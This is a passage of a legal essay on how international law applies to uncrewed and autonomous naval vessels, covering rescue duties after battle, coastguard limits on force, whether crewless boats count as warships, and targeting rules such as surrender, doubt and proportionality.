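Navies have already had this argument about submarines. A submarine has a small crew and little spare room, and it must surface to pick anyone up, which puts it in great danger. In September 1942, Allied forces attacked a German submarine while it was helping survivors of the *Laconia*, a British liner that the Germans had sunk. Admiral Karl Dönitz, who commanded the German submarine fleet, then forbade his crews to attempt any rescues.

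This order was among the charges against Dönitz at Nuremberg. His defence argued that a submarine's own security comes before rescue, and that its lack of space and need to hide called for special treatment. The tribunal did not accept that as an excuse. A 1936 protocol generally required a submarine to bring a merchant ship's passengers and crew to a place of safety before sinking the ship, and the tribunal reasoned that a commander who could not do this had to let the ship go. It found that Dönitz had broken the protocol, but it did not base his sentence on those breaches, partly because Britain and the United States had waged submarine warfare in similar ways.

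The judgment supports the view that a vessel's lack of room for survivors should limit what it may attack, rather than excuse it from rescue. But it's a narrow precedent for uncrewed boats. The protocol protected merchant ships and made their passengers' safety a condition of sinking them. Article 18 applies after battles between warships as well, and it doesn't make the ability to rescue a condition of attacking. The tribunal's lenient sentence also suggests that a rescue rule is hard to enforce when all the major navies have found it inconvenient.

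Submarine crews had a better excuse for leaving people in the water than the operators of most uncrewed boats would have. If a submarine surfaced beside a liferaft and an aircraft found it there, fifty men might die. If an uncrewed surface boat stops beside a raft, its owner risks only the boat. An underwater drone is harder to judge because, like a crewed submarine, it depends on hiding, but it is more expendable. Sparrow and colleagues suggest that it might release flotation devices while staying submerged.

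### The rescue off Oman

Early on 9 June 2026, local time, a US Army Apache helicopter came down in the sea off Oman with two soldiers aboard. President Trump blamed Iran, while Central Command gave no cause. The soldiers were found by a Corsair, an uncrewed boat belonging to Task Force 59, which runs the US Navy's uncrewed systems in the region. They got aboard, and the boat took them to another spot on the water, where a helicopter hoisted them up, according to MarineLink's *US Navy Drone Rescues Apache Helicopter Crew* (2026). The rescue took about two hours. American officials called it the first time an uncrewed surface vessel had rescued a crew at sea.

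People did much of the work in this rescue. A Central Command spokesman told Reuters that somebody chose this Corsair because it was close by and suited to the job. The aviators boarded it themselves, and a helicopter crew later lifted them off. It is not public who or what steered the boat, and gCaptain's *Billion-Dollar USV Builder Saronic Scores Operational Milestone in Oman Rescue* reported that details of the recovery remained limited. Bryan Clark, a naval drone specialist at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, thought a person had most likely steered it with a joystick to make sure it reached the right place. Infobae's *Cómo es el dron marítimo que usó EEUU en el rescate* (2026), which relayed his comments to the BBC, reported that the other experts agreed. They all inferred this from how such boats work, without an official account.

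Even so, the rescue went beyond what Sparrow and colleagues expected in 2017. They thought that taking survivors on board was probably beyond the technology of the time, and that only uncrewed ships the size of a small warship would ever be able to do it. Nine years later the Corsair, which is about as long as a small fishing boat, took two soldiers on board. But Sparrow and colleagues had imagined a ship that would look after wounded prisoners for days, while the Corsair only had to carry soldiers in stable condition to a helicopter.

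We can't tell from one success how often such a rescue would work. Nobody has published how rough the sea was, how the Corsair found the men, or whether attempts with other boats had failed. An unconscious man could not have climbed aboard. The boat's operators also had every reason to look for the two aviators, who were on their side. A navy's orders would determine whether it sent a Corsair to pick up enemy sailors, and we can infer little about those orders from a rescue of its own soldiers.

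The legal effect may be larger than the technical one. After June 2026, the United States can hardly claim that a Corsair cannot help people in the water. If one is nearby after a battle, and sending it wouldn't be too dangerous or leave a vital task undone, doing so seems to be a "possible" measure under Article 18. A Corsair can carry roughly the weight of five adults, so it could not save a whole ship's company, and one packed with explosives would be unsafe to climb onto.

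### Possible for which vessel?

Suppose two navies buy the same armed boat. One pays for a camera that can find people in the water and a radio that can report them, and the other buys neither. Each navy's boat sinks an enemy patrol craft at night, leaving twenty sailors in the water, and no other vessel can reach them before morning. What rescue measures were possible for each navy?

On one reading, "possible" refers to the equipment the navy has when the fighting stops. The first navy must report the sailors, while the second can do nothing and breaks no rule. The wording supports this reading, since Article 18 applies "after each engagement", when it's too late to redesign a boat. The ICRC's commentary also relies on the circumstances and on what commanders can reasonably know. The long history of mines and torpedoes supports this reading too, because states never treated the design of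 those weapons as a breach of the duty to rescue.

The problem with this reading is that the navy that bought less capable boats has the lighter duty. On the other reading, "possible" includes what the state could have built, so the second navy failed in its duty when it ordered boats that could not help. This extends Halog's argument about preparation from Article 98 to war. Sparrow and colleagues consider a similar reading of Article 18, and the commentary offers some support for it by stating that the duty falls on the party as a whole. That party includes the people who buy a navy's boats as well as the officer who sends them out.

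But this reading sets no limit on what a state must provide, since a state could always have bought another rescue ship or put a raft on every drone. The reading would need a limit based on what is reasonable, and lawyers would disagree about that for every type of boat. Sending a radio message is easy for a boat that already has a radio, while no one could reasonably expect a sickbay on a 24-foot boat. Most of the argument would be about equipment in between, such as an inflatable raft.

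The first reading is probably closer to how a court would apply Article 18 today. The second is stronger for Article 98, because a flag state's duty to regulate its ships applies at all times, including while they are being designed. Even under the first reading, a navy has much to do, because the duty takes into account all the party's resources, not only the boat that fired. Before the mission, a commander could keep a crewed ship within reach, or send one boat without explosives behind the others. If she knows that the boats cannot help and makes no other arrangement, it is hard to accept that she is claiming in good faith that nothing was possible.

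### What the boat would have to do

The first function is detecting people. Sparrow and colleagues call detecting a single person in the water "a formidable challenge", but they think a sophisticated vessel nearby could plausibly find a liferaft, or a lifejacket that gives off light or a signal. Clark says the Corsair has a 360-degree camera, long-range radar and a sensor that picks up communications, all presumably chosen for surveillance rather than for finding swimmers. A human watching the video might recognise a head between waves that software had classified as foam, if the link works and somebody is watching.

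Once the boat has detected people, it should report their position, the time and a rough count to its operator. Sparrow and colleagues expect the burden of passing on a location to be generally small, because even the most autonomous vessel needs some means of receiving its orders. The burden is that a transmission can reveal the boat to the enemy. A navy might delay the message to avoid this, but if the water is cold, a delay of a few hours could make the message useless.

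People in the water drift, so their position soon goes out of date, which is a reason for the boat to stay nearby and keep updating it. In a test earlier in 2026, eight Corsairs operated for several days more than 70 nautical miles offshore, and gCaptain reports that they spent long periods waiting on station. Saronic said the test showed the boats could stay in place for extended periods. Following a drifting swimmer is a different task, and the boat would also have to keep its propulsion away from the swimmer. Its software would need a rule for when helping the swimmer matters more than the mission, which is harder to write than a rule against firing.

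The most useful thing a small boat could give people without taking them aboard is something to keep them afloat. Sparrow and colleagues propose that uncrewed vessels carry liferafts or other floats to keep people alive until someone else arrives. A packed raft for a few people weighs far less than a Corsair can carry, though it would take up room that a navy might want for fuel or weapons. The raft would have to open without a crew's help, and survivors would have to be able to reach it and get in.

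Finally, the boat or its operator has to call for help from someone who can complete the rescue, usually the coastal rescue authorities and any ships in the area in peacetime. A two-way voice link, like the one in the draft IMO code, would let survivors describe their injuries and hear that help is coming. After a battle, the nearest ship may belong to the enemy, and Sparrow and colleagues include enemy forces among those a boat could alert. A navy would have to decide before the mission whether its boats may call the enemy for help.

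## When may a machine stop, disable or fire on a boat outside war?

When a coastguard wants to stop a boat because its crew may be smuggling drugs or fishing illegally, law-enforcement rules limit how much force it can use. The patrol vessel must first signal the boat to stop. It may then fire warning shots, and after that shoot at the engine or steering. It may shoot at people only as a last resort to protect life. Before each step, somebody has to make a judgement about the people on the other boat.

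UNCLOS has no general article on how much force a state may use to arrest a ship, so lawyers take the rules mainly from three disputes and from human rights law. Petrig's *Human Rights and Law Enforcement at Sea* compares policing at sea with policing on land, since both can involve coercion and sometimes deadly force. Few people still doubt that human rights apply at sea. Wilson's *Human Rights and Maritime Law Enforcement* (2016) counts more than a dozen court rulings, mainly in Europe and Africa, that followed operations to stop ships between 2009 and 2015.

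### Three ships

In March 1929 a US Coast Guard cutter sank the *I'm Alone*, a Canadian schooner that smuggled liquor, about 200 miles from the American coast. One of the crew drowned. Two commissioners, one from each country, later accepted that if the cutter had a right to chase the schooner, it could have used necessary and reasonable force to seize her, and might have been blameless if she had sunk as a result. But they found that the cutter had sunk her on purpose, without justification.

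In 1961 a Danish frigate arrested a Scottish trawler, the *Red Crusader*, near the Faroe Islands and put two men on board. The skipper shut them in and headed for home, and the frigate fired at the trawler. A commission of enquiry found that the Danes had used too much force, because they had fired solid shot without warning and endangered lives without proven need.

In October 1997 a Guinean patrol boat fired live rounds at the *Saiga*, a tanker that sold fuel to fishing boats off West Africa. Officers then boarded without meeting resistance, shot at the engine to stop it and seriously injured two people. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) ruled against Guinea in *The M/V "SAIGA" (No. 2) Case* (1999), holding that states must avoid force as far as possible and, where force is unavoidable, use only what is reasonable and necessary. The tanker was heavily loaded and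 could do only ten knots, so the Guineans could have caught and boarded it without shooting.

The judgment also describes the normal order of steps, from a recognised signal to force as a last resort, and requires a further warning before force is used. Drew, in *MV Saiga (No. 2) Case*, considers the judgment the most accurate guide of the three to modern practice. MARSEC COE (2021), a NATO-accredited maritime security centre, recommends the same sequence to navies and treats deadly force as "the exception rather than the rule".

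The *I'm Alone* commissioners could accept an accidental sinking during a reasonable use of force. ITLOS now requires all efforts to avoid endangering life, which makes such an accident harder to excuse. The owner of an armed machine therefore cannot defend a sinking simply by arguing that the software was aiming at the engine.

### From the signal to the last resort

Suppose an armed coastguard boat with nobody on board comes up behind a wooden motorboat at dusk, in the coastguard's own waters. The coastguard has good reason to suspect the motorboat of smuggling.

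The boat must first signal the motorboat to stop. UNCLOS requires a "visual or auditory" signal before a hot pursuit, a chase that begins in a state's coastal waters and continues onto the high seas. Petrig (2023) explains in *Maritime Security in the Age of Autonomous Ships* that an arbitration tribunal has interpreted these words in light of modern technology, and patrol vessels now generally use radio instead of flags or megaphones. Klein (2019) thinks a crewless boat could send the signal itself or relay one from its base (*Maritime Autonomous Vehicles within the International Law Framework to Enhance Maritime Security*).

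Sending the signal is easy, but somebody has to judge whether the skipper understood it. His radio may be off, or he may not speak the language. He may also have understood the signal but decided that an armed boat with no visible crew belongs to pirates.

If the motorboat keeps going, the coastguard boat can make its warnings harder to miss. RSIS (2017), a Singapore school of international studies, lists smoke and signal flares, then warning shots or "bumping" the other ship. A warning shot normally lands in the water ahead of the boat. Bumping is rare, though two Soviet warships did it to American warships off Crimea in 1988.

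Before firing a warning shot, somebody has to judge why the motorboat has not stopped. It may be fleeing, but its throttle may also have jammed, or the skipper may be rushing an injured man to port. The shot might persuade a smuggler to stop, but it would only frighten a man in distress. An officer close enough to the boat might notice somebody waving a shirt for help.

The people giving a warning can also be wrong about how clear it was. gCaptain's *'Galaxy Leader' Capture Reignites Fears Over Mideast Shipping* describes an incident in which a small boat approached a ship with a military security team on board. The ship reported that it had tried the radio, flashed its lights and sounded warnings before the team fired warning shots into the water. When the boat kept coming, the team fired at it, killing one person and injuring others. The people on the boat were mostly Indian fishermen,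 and the survivors' statements implied that nobody had given any visible or audible warning.

The next step is disabling fire, which means shooting at a vessel's engine or steering to stop it without harming those on board. US Coast Guard marksmen do this from helicopters, usually against the outboard motors of drug boats. Somebody has to judge who is on the boat and where they are. A man steering by hand sits within arm's reach of the motor, and migrants may be lying under a tarpaulin, hidden from cameras. If the shot works, it leaves people adrift who may soon need rescue, so before firing, the coastguard should have a way to reach them.

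Principle 9 of the 1990 UN Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms by Law Enforcement Officials allows police to fire at a person to stop an imminent threat of death or serious injury, and in a few related cases, such as arresting someone who presents that kind of danger and resists. Police may fire only when milder means are insufficient, and may kill intentionally only when that is strictly unavoidable to protect life. The principles do not bind states as a treaty does, but they are the usual standard for judging police shootings.

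A smuggler who is only running away doesn't meet this test, so the coastguard may have to let him escape. If a man on the motorboat raises something long and thin, somebody has to judge whether it is a rifle or a boathook, whether he means to use it, and whether anyone is within range. Software could follow the steps in order much more easily than it could make the judgements needed between them.

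### A machine has no life to defend

Police officers who shoot people often say they feared for their own lives, and the law accepts this if the danger was real or they had good reason to believe it was. This defence does not apply when a crewless boat fires to protect itself. Principle 9 is about preventing death and serious injury, which a boat cannot suffer. The boat is property, and police may not kill people merely to protect property, however valuable.

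Suppose three armed men in a skiff start to tow away the uncrewed coastguard boat. If officers were on board, they could reasonably fear for their lives and might be entitled to fire. With nobody on board, the men threaten only property, so shooting them would be unlawful, and so would ramming the skiff if this would probably drown them. The boat or its operator can speed away, sound a siren, film the men, lock the controls, cut power to the gun or call a crewed ship. Force that is unlikely to injure anyone, such as a water jet, may also be lawful. If none of this works, the coastguard must let the men take the boat and look for them later.

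Treaty rules on boarding lead to a similar result. Under Article 8bis of the 2005 version of the SUA Convention, a treaty against violent crime at sea, states must avoid force unless they need it to keep their officials and the people on board safe, or someone obstructs the officials. A crewless boat carries no officials to keep safe. A state might argue that the skiff is obstructing the operator ashore, but the treaty would then allow only the minimum force that is necessary and reasonable, which could hardly include killing the men.

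The boat may still use force to protect other people. If a motorboat full of explosives is heading for a ferry and only the coastguard boat is close enough to stop it, the danger to the passengers can justify shooting. A threat to the coastguard boat alone does not justify shooting, even if the boat carries a machine gun. Thieves might use the gun to kill somebody next month, but that danger isn't imminent.

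Some military rules are looser than human rights law. The US Defense Department lets its guards use deadly force to prevent the theft or sabotage of assets it considers vital to national security, which might include an advanced boat. But a department's policy cannot lower the legal standard.

If another state's forces attack the boat, the law differs again because the UN Charter governs self-defence between states. Even then, people seem to give the loss of a machine less weight than the loss of life. After Iran shot down a US surveillance drone in June 2019, President Trump said he had called off a retaliatory attack because it might have killed 150 people, which was not proportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft.

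Taking away self-defence as a reason to shoot could save lives. The security team that fired on the fishermen could not safely wait to find out why the boat was approaching, because by then it might have hit their ship. A crewless boat can wait, because at worst its owner loses the boat. This is probably the best argument for using such boats in policing, but it holds only if their operators don't treat every threat to the machine as a threat to somebody nearby.

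The UN Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the main treaty on civil and political rights, addressed autonomous weapons in paragraph 65 of its General Comment 36 on the right to life (2018). It warned that weapons "lacking in human compassion and judgement" raise difficult legal and ethical questions, including who is responsible for their use. It concluded that states should not develop such weapons and put them into operation, in war or in peace, unless it is established that their use complies with the right to life and other international law.

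General comments are not binding, and this one stops short of a ban, but it places the burden of proof on the state that wants to use the weapon. That burden would be hard to meet in policing, because a coastguard would have to show beforehand that its boat could reliably tell an imminent threat to life from a frightened man holding a boathook. If an operator ashore makes that judgement and fires the gun, Principle 9 applies to the operator in the same way.

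### Who may make the stop?

A crewless boat could follow every step correctly and still break the law, because only certain vessels may legally stop foreign ships. Warships are among them, but Article 29 of UNCLOS requires a warship to be "under the command of an officer" and "manned by a crew" subject to military discipline. It must also belong to a state's armed forces and carry external marks showing its nationality.

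On a strict reading, a warship's officer and crew have to be on board. *Unmanned offender and enforcer vessels and the multi-dimensional concept of 'ship'* (Petrig, 2021) reports that the scholars McKenzie and McLaughlin lean towards this view. Another scholar, Heintschel von Heinegg, thinks a crewless craft could be a warship if the people who control it remotely are under military discipline.

Petrig asks why a warship must be manned. In war, the requirement reserves the right to fight at sea for regular forces that answer to a state. In peacetime, it lets other ships be sure that no private vessel is interfering with them. Lawyers disagree about whether a commander and crew ashore can serve these purposes, and she thinks the answer depends on the technology and the rule in question. Looking at purpose seems better than arguing about the word "manned" alone, since the drafters had no reason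 to imagine a warship with nobody on it.

Imura, in *Unmanned Maritime Systems and Warships*, uses history to support the remote reading. Governments used to license privately owned ships, called privateers, to attack the enemy, and privateers often abused the privilege. States abolished privateering in 1856, and a 1907 treaty then set conditions for converting merchant ships into warships. Those conditions later influenced Article 29. On this account, the drafters cared more about the crew's discipline than about where the crew was.

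Imura, a legal adviser to Japan's navy, concludes that a vessel can be a warship if people operate it remotely, or if they supervise it and can veto what it does. He excludes a vessel that acts without any human involvement after launch, because a commander must be aware of the operations under his or her command. He accepts that a commander need not make every decision. The captain of a large ship may not follow every action on board, but can at least ask the crew what they are doing.

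Coastguards may be able to avoid this argument. Klein points out that UNCLOS also gives the powers of hot pursuit and visit (boarding a foreign ship on the high seas on suspicion of piracy and a few other grounds) to other government ships. These must be clearly marked, identifiable as being on government service and authorised for the task. None of these conditions mentions a crew. So if a crewless boat counts as a ship, a state can probably give it these powers by marking it clearly as a government vessel and authorising it by regulation.

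Even then, an uncrewed boat can do only part of the work, because somebody still has to board the suspect ship to search it and collect evidence, at least until robots can. Klein thinks the boat could follow the ship until a crewed vessel arrives, much as UNCLOS already allows an aircraft to start a pursuit that a ship finishes. This could suit long chases, such as the 21-day pursuit of the *Viarsa 1*, a suspected illegal fishing vessel. A camera could also read the ship's markings, and staff ashore could check them with the state whose flag it flies.

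An early case split the work between a machine and a boarding team. In 2010 an uncrewed helicopter on a test flight from a US frigate found a suspected drug boat in the eastern Pacific and tracked it for hours. The frigate's boarding team then stopped the boat and seized 60 kilograms of cocaine.

The people on the other boat also have to know who is stopping them. Petrig explains that under Article 8bis officials must wear uniform or be otherwise identifiable, and must show identity documents to the ship's master when they board. She asks how this could work when the suspect vessel has no crew to check the documents. A crewless patrol boat raises a similar problem because it has no officer to show them. Petrig mentions electronic authentication as a possible substitute, but a fisherman in a wooden motorboat is unlikely to have the equipment for it.

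Disabling fire is easier to justify if the suspect vessel is crewless, because it endangers nobody on board. Spanish police have already seized underwater drones that could each carry about 200 kilograms of drugs. The coastguard would still have to be sure that nobody was on board.

The law on these questions is not settled. In *Maritime Law Enforcement in the Era of Autonomous Ships*, Karim and Proelss (2025) argue that the rules depend on how autonomous the vehicle is, where the operation takes place and how it affects the people on the vessel. They also argue that the human rights standards need further refinement.

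### The strikes on suspected drug boats

Since early September 2025, US forces have attacked dozens of speedboats that they suspected of carrying drugs, mostly in international waters of the Pacific and the Caribbean. *Recent Changes in U.S. At-Sea Interdiction of Illicit Narcotics* (Lewis, 2026) puts the number of strikes as high as 78 by 19 September 2026, though some counts are in the 60s. Nearly all came from the air. The strikes show how much depends on whether the rules of war or of policing apply, but they are not evidence about how autonomous weapons behave, because people ordered them.

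Under the rules of policing, the strikes were unlawful unless somebody's life was in imminent danger, and a boat carrying cocaine towards a distant coast does not usually create such danger. Lewis, a maritime lawyer, compares the strikes with the Coast Guard's established practice of boarding such boats, seizing the drugs and using them as evidence to send the smugglers to prison. A strike typically destroys the boat, the cargo and most or all of the people on board, leaving little evidence of whether the suspicion was correct.

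The Trump administration argues that the United States is in an armed conflict with Latin American drug cartels, so the rules of war apply. If so, American forces could treat cartel fighters as targets and attack them without a signal or a warning shot. Secretary of State Marco Rubio also made a practical argument in September 2025, saying that seizing drug boats had not worked because the cartels plan for losing a small part of their cargo.

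Critics reply that a government cannot create an armed conflict by announcing one. Under IHL, an armed conflict with a non-state group requires that the group be armed and organised, and that the fighting be sustained and above a certain intensity. Selling drugs is a crime, but it does not count as fighting, even when the drugs kill their users. According to Lewis, a UN Human Rights Council report of 21 September 2026 found that the strikes breached international law and said that they could amount to crimes against humanity.

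The critics have the stronger argument on the public evidence, because nearly all the known violence at sea has come from the American side. Rubio's point about seizures is a reason to want different rules, but it doesn't show that a war exists.

The first strike left two men alive in the water, holding on to the wreckage, and American forces killed them in a second strike. In December 2025 the White House confirmed that Admiral Frank Bradley had ordered the second strike and said he had acted lawfully, with authority from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth.

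If the rules of policing applied, this was an unlawful killing, because the two men threatened nobody. The rules of war would normally forbid it too, because the men were shipwrecked. The Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* gives an order to fire on the shipwrecked as an example of a clearly illegal order.

So to defend the second strike, the government has to show both that there was a war and that the two men were still taking part in it. Members of Congress who watched the video disagreed about whether they were. Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, said the men were trying to turn their boat back over so they could stay in the fight. Representative Jim Himes, a Democrat, said he saw two people in clear distress on a destroyed boat, with no means of moving it.

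## Which rules of war depend on human judgement?

Senator Cotton and Representative Himes watched the same video and disagreed about whether the two men on the wreck were still fighting. A sharper picture might not have helped, because they disagreed about what the men were trying to do. An autonomous weapon system relies on similar information when it compares images and other sensor readings with a target profile. That information is nearly enough to apply some rules of war. Other rules depend on things no sensor measures: a person's intentions, events elsewhere in the war, or how many civilian deaths a military gain justifies.

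### From warships to fishing boats

Under Article 52 of Additional Protocol I, an object is a military objective only if it contributes effectively to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time.

A warship meets the first part of the test for a military objective by its nature, which will be the same next week. Its shape, radar emissions and engine noise usually differ from those of a merchant ship, so a target profile can describe it fairly well. The ICRC therefore thinks an autonomous weapon is less likely to hit a civilian object when its users send it only against such targets. Wood (2025), in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, goes further, claiming that no civilian vessel could reasonably be mistaken for a fighting ship. In his view,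 telling lawful targets from unlawful ones is mostly object recognition when the target is military equipment.

A ship that matches the profile may still be unlawful to attack. It may belong to a neutral navy that owns ships of the same class. It may have surrendered, or it may be on its way to the scrapyard, in which case sinking it would gain the attacker nothing. A commander can resolve much of this uncertainty before the mission by finding out which navies have ships in the area.

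A fishing boat used for scouting is a much harder case. In a similar example from land warfare, the ICRC says that a civilian vehicle an army borrows to carry soldiers to the front is a military objective only while the army uses it that way. By the same reasoning, a fishing boat probably contributes to military action while its skipper radios the positions of passing warships to the enemy, and stops doing so when he goes back to fishing.

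When a fishing boat starts reporting a fleet's position, its hull, speed and engine noise may not change. A sensor can detect the change in its radio transmissions, but skippers also use the radio to ask about fish prices, so somebody has to understand the message and know who is receiving it. Translation software could probably handle a message in plain speech, so part of this problem is technical. If the skipper speaks in code, the attacker needs intelligence from elsewhere. And if he has already reported the fleet's position and gone home, sinking his boat may no longer offer a definite military advantage.

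The people on board have their own legal status. Civilians lose their protection from attack only while they take a direct part in hostilities. Wood points out that a man firing at soldiers is a lawful target whether he is a regular fighter or a farmer, and software might recognise what he is doing. But Wood accepts that acting as a lookout, carrying supplies to a fighting unit or directing mortar fire by mobile phone can also count, and these are harder to detect. He suggests that a cautious program would treat all such people as civilians until it had conclusive evidence. That would be lawful, but the weapon would be of little use against them.

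Sometimes the legality of an attack depends on the target's motive. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. If he wants to help the enemy, he is taking a direct part in hostilities and soldiers may attack him. If he is stealing for personal gain, they may not attack him on that ground. A camera would record the same theft in both cases. A guard could not be certain of his motive either, but she might infer that he was stealing for personal gain if she knew he had been taking copper pipe from the base all month.

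### Surrendering to a machine

Surrender protects people from attack only if they clearly express their intention to surrender. Critics of autonomous weapons argue that machines cannot recognise intentions. Wood replies that the attacker therefore doesn't have to guess at anyone's thoughts. Soldiers can put down their weapons and raise their hands, and a ship can lower its flag. He thinks machines can reliably recognise such signals, and reports that some systems already can.

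This answers the objection about reading minds well, but it makes surrender sound more standardised than it is. The ICRC notes that states have never agreed on a single method of surrendering. Belgium and France treat a white flag as a surrender, while the United States and Canada treat it as a request to talk. Sensor readings of a soldier lowering his rifle to raise his hands may also resemble those of a soldier about to shoulder his.

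At sea, a crew that wants to surrender also has to know what the machine can detect. A sailor with binoculars can see a ship lower its flag, but radar can't detect this. The captain could stop the engines, turn the guns away and announce the surrender by radio, and still not know whether any of this will make an uncrewed boat hold its fire. Navies could solve part of the problem by publishing a signal, such as a radio message or a pattern of lights, that their uncrewed boats always treat as surrender. An enemy might fake the signal, just as it can already fake a white flag.

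The wounded and the shipwrecked may be unable to signal. Additional Protocol I protects a person whom the attacker "should" recognise as hors de combat, and Wood argues that this depends on what the attacker is in a position to see. A soldier clearing a trench may see that an enemy is too badly hurt to fight, but the pilot of a fast aircraft firing on the same trench cannot, and the law does not require him to. On this view, what an autonomous weapon's user must recognise depends partly on the weapon's sensors and its distance from the target.

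That fits how the law has treated artillery and torpedoes, but it has the same drawback as the narrow reading of the duty to rescue, because a navy that buys worse cameras is required to spare fewer people.

The rule against denial of quarter forbids fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors. The ICRC thinks that weapons which target people without being able to recognise surrender or serious wounds may break that rule, especially when an attacker uses them in large numbers. One pilot may fail to notice a wounded man, but a commander who sends out a thousand drones that cannot recognise the wounded knows beforehand that they will probably kill some of them.

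A weapon that attacks only large ships creates less of this danger. If its target profile is the radar signature of a frigate, a person in the water won't match it, so the weapon doesn't need to identify the person as shipwrecked to avoid attacking them. The danger is greater when the profile includes small craft, because a crowded liferaft might resemble one.

### When in doubt

Additional Protocol I also requires an attacker to treat a person as a civilian if there is doubt about whether they are one. A similar presumption covers objects that normally have a civilian use, though lawyers disagree about whether it binds states outside the treaty, such as the United States.

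Schmitt and Thurnher, then lawyers at the US Naval War College, argue in *Out of the Loop* (2013) that a slight doubt does not trigger the presumption of civilian status. They think an attacker must hold back when the doubt would make a reasonable attacker hesitate in the same circumstances. They suggest that software could express this doubt as a number. A small body, which might be a child's, would lower the estimated likelihood that a person is a combatant, and a weapon in the person's hands would raise it. The machine would attack only if the estimate were above a threshold that people had chosen.

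Suppose the threshold is 95 per cent. Even if the software's estimates are accurate, which its developers would have to show by testing, a boat that attacks a hundred targets at exactly that level of confidence will be wrong about five of them. Whether this is acceptable depends on where the boat is. Schmitt and Thurnher accept that more doubt is tolerable on an active battlefield than in a quiet area, so a threshold that is right for a battle outside an enemy base may be too low for a strait full of ferries ten miles away.

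Because a machine has no life to protect, it can wait when the evidence is unclear, in war as in policing. Schmitt and Thurnher suggest that it might hold its fire until an enemy shoots at it. As an example of human error, they cite the USS *Vincennes*, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. The ship's computers correctly showed that the aircraft was climbing, but the crew believed it was descending to attack them. This is fair evidence that having a person in charge does not guarantee a good decision. It is weaker evidence for autonomy, because knowing that an aircraft is climbing gives a reason to doubt that it is attacking but does not identify it as an airliner.

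### How many lives is a missile boat worth?

The proportionality rule counts only military advantage that is concrete and direct. As a rough formula, it makes an attack unlawful if

H > r × A

where H is the expected civilian harm, A is the anticipated advantage and r is the exchange rate between them, meaning the amount of civilian harm that one unit of advantage can justify.

Suppose an enemy missile boat is tied up in a fishing harbour and an uncrewed boat could sink it tonight. Planners estimate a one-in-four chance that a fishing boat with eight people aboard will be alongside. If it is, they estimate that all eight would die, so the expected harm is a quarter of eight, or two deaths. On the navy's own scale, sinking the missile boat is worth four points.

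If one point justifies one death, the navy may accept up to four expected deaths, and the attack is lawful. It becomes unlawful if one point justifies only a quarter of a death, because the navy may then accept only one. The answer changes when the rate passes half a death per point. No sensor could reveal which answer is right, because the facts in the harbour are the same at either rate.

The law does not set a rate for weighing civilian harm against military advantage. According to Schmitt and Thurnher, it contains no accepted definition of "excessive" civilian harm. The treaty also has no points scale, and it doesn't settle whether a one-in-four chance of eight deaths is as bad as two certain deaths.

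Software can help most with estimating the expected harm. American forces already do this with a standard method that accounts for a weapon's precision and blast, the structure of nearby buildings and the chance that people are inside. Schmitt and Thurnher think a machine could do these calculations. But they explain that the result determines only how senior an officer must approve the attack, and that officer still has to decide whether the harm is excessive. The estimate may also omit indirect harm, which the ICRC counts if it was reasonably foreseeable, however long after the attack it occurs. In the harbour example, this might mean hunger in a town whose food supply depends on a pier that the explosion destroys.

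The advantage is harder to measure because it depends on how the war is going. In an example from Schmitt and Thurnher, an attack on a command post is expected to kill five civilians. The same attack brings a greater advantage early in the war than when the enemy's forces are already in disarray.

Lawyers deal with this uncertainty by asking what a reasonable commander would have done in the same circumstances, with the information reasonably available at the time. Judging commanders on the information they had is known as the Rendulic rule, after a German general tried at Nuremberg in the *Hostages Case*. A commander who reasonably expects an attack to kill five civilians does not break the proportionality rule if it kills fifteen, provided that five deaths would not have been excessive.

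The standard excludes extreme choices, since no reasonable commander would accept five hundred civilian deaths to sink one missile boat. But the standard probably doesn't settle the harbour example, where two careful commanders could choose different rates and both act lawfully. Schmitt and Thurnher note that, according to a commentary the ICRC published on the protocol, commanders have a "fairly broad margin of judgment".

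Software turns that margin of judgement into a single setting. Schmitt and Thurnher suggest that a limit of one civilian death per enemy tank would generally be reasonable in intense fighting. A defence ministry might be embarrassed to defend such a number in public, although commanders apply some rate whenever they approve an attack they expect to kill civilians. The number also has wider effects than one officer's decision, because if two hundred boats run the same software, a bad choice affects all of them until somebody changes it.

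The simplest solution is to set the limit on civilian harm at zero, so that the machine never attacks if it predicts any. Nobody then has to decide how many civilian deaths would be justified to destroy a missile boat. The machine still has to determine whether civilians are nearby, which is much easier in an empty stretch of ocean than in a harbour at night.

### One hour or thirty days

The ICRC holds that an attack starts when the system is activated. If so, the commander has to judge every possible strike in advance, which gets harder the longer the mission lasts.

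Dating the attack from activation has a slightly odd result. If a boat patrols for a month and meets nobody, there seems to have been no attack, so whether the commander started one at activation depends on whom the boat meets later. This may matter less in practice than in theory, because some of the duties in Article 57 also bind people who plan an attack, so the commander would have legal duties to meet before activation even if the attack began later.

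A boat might guard a patch of sea that two vessels enter every hour, nearly all of them civilian. On a one-hour mission, the commander has to think about roughly two vessels. She can check the radar, send an aircraft to identify whatever is approaching, and then activate the boat.

On a thirty-day mission about 1,440 vessels will enter, and many of them will still be in port when she activates the boat. If the software misidentifies one civilian vessel in 10,000 as a warship, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one mistaken strike is about 0.02 per cent over the hour and 13 per cent over the thirty days.

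The commander's information also goes out of date. A fishing season may open, a ferry company may change its route, a neutral navy may send ships, or the two sides may agree a ceasefire. Few of these changes are likely within an hour, but she has to expect some of them over thirty days.

The longest mission she can assess in advance depends on how quickly the target's legal status can change. A submarine remains a military vessel for the whole month, so a thirty-day mission against enemy submarines might pass the ICRC's test in waters without civilian traffic. A fishing boat may start and stop scouting within an hour. A sailor can be wounded or surrender within seconds, so even the one-hour mission is much too long for attacks on people. This is largely why the ICRC finds it difficult to imagine realistic combat situations where using autonomous weapons against people would not carry a significant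 risk of violations.

Article 57 creates a further problem for long missions because it requires an attacker, as far as feasible, to call off or pause a strike once it is clear that the target is civilian or that the strike would cause excessive civilian harm. The ICRC concludes that instructions given before the attack are not enough alone. It also argues that choosing an autonomous weapon does not excuse the attacker from precautions that another weapon would have allowed. If a remotely controlled boat could do the same job and let an operator call off the strike, the commander may have to use that boat.

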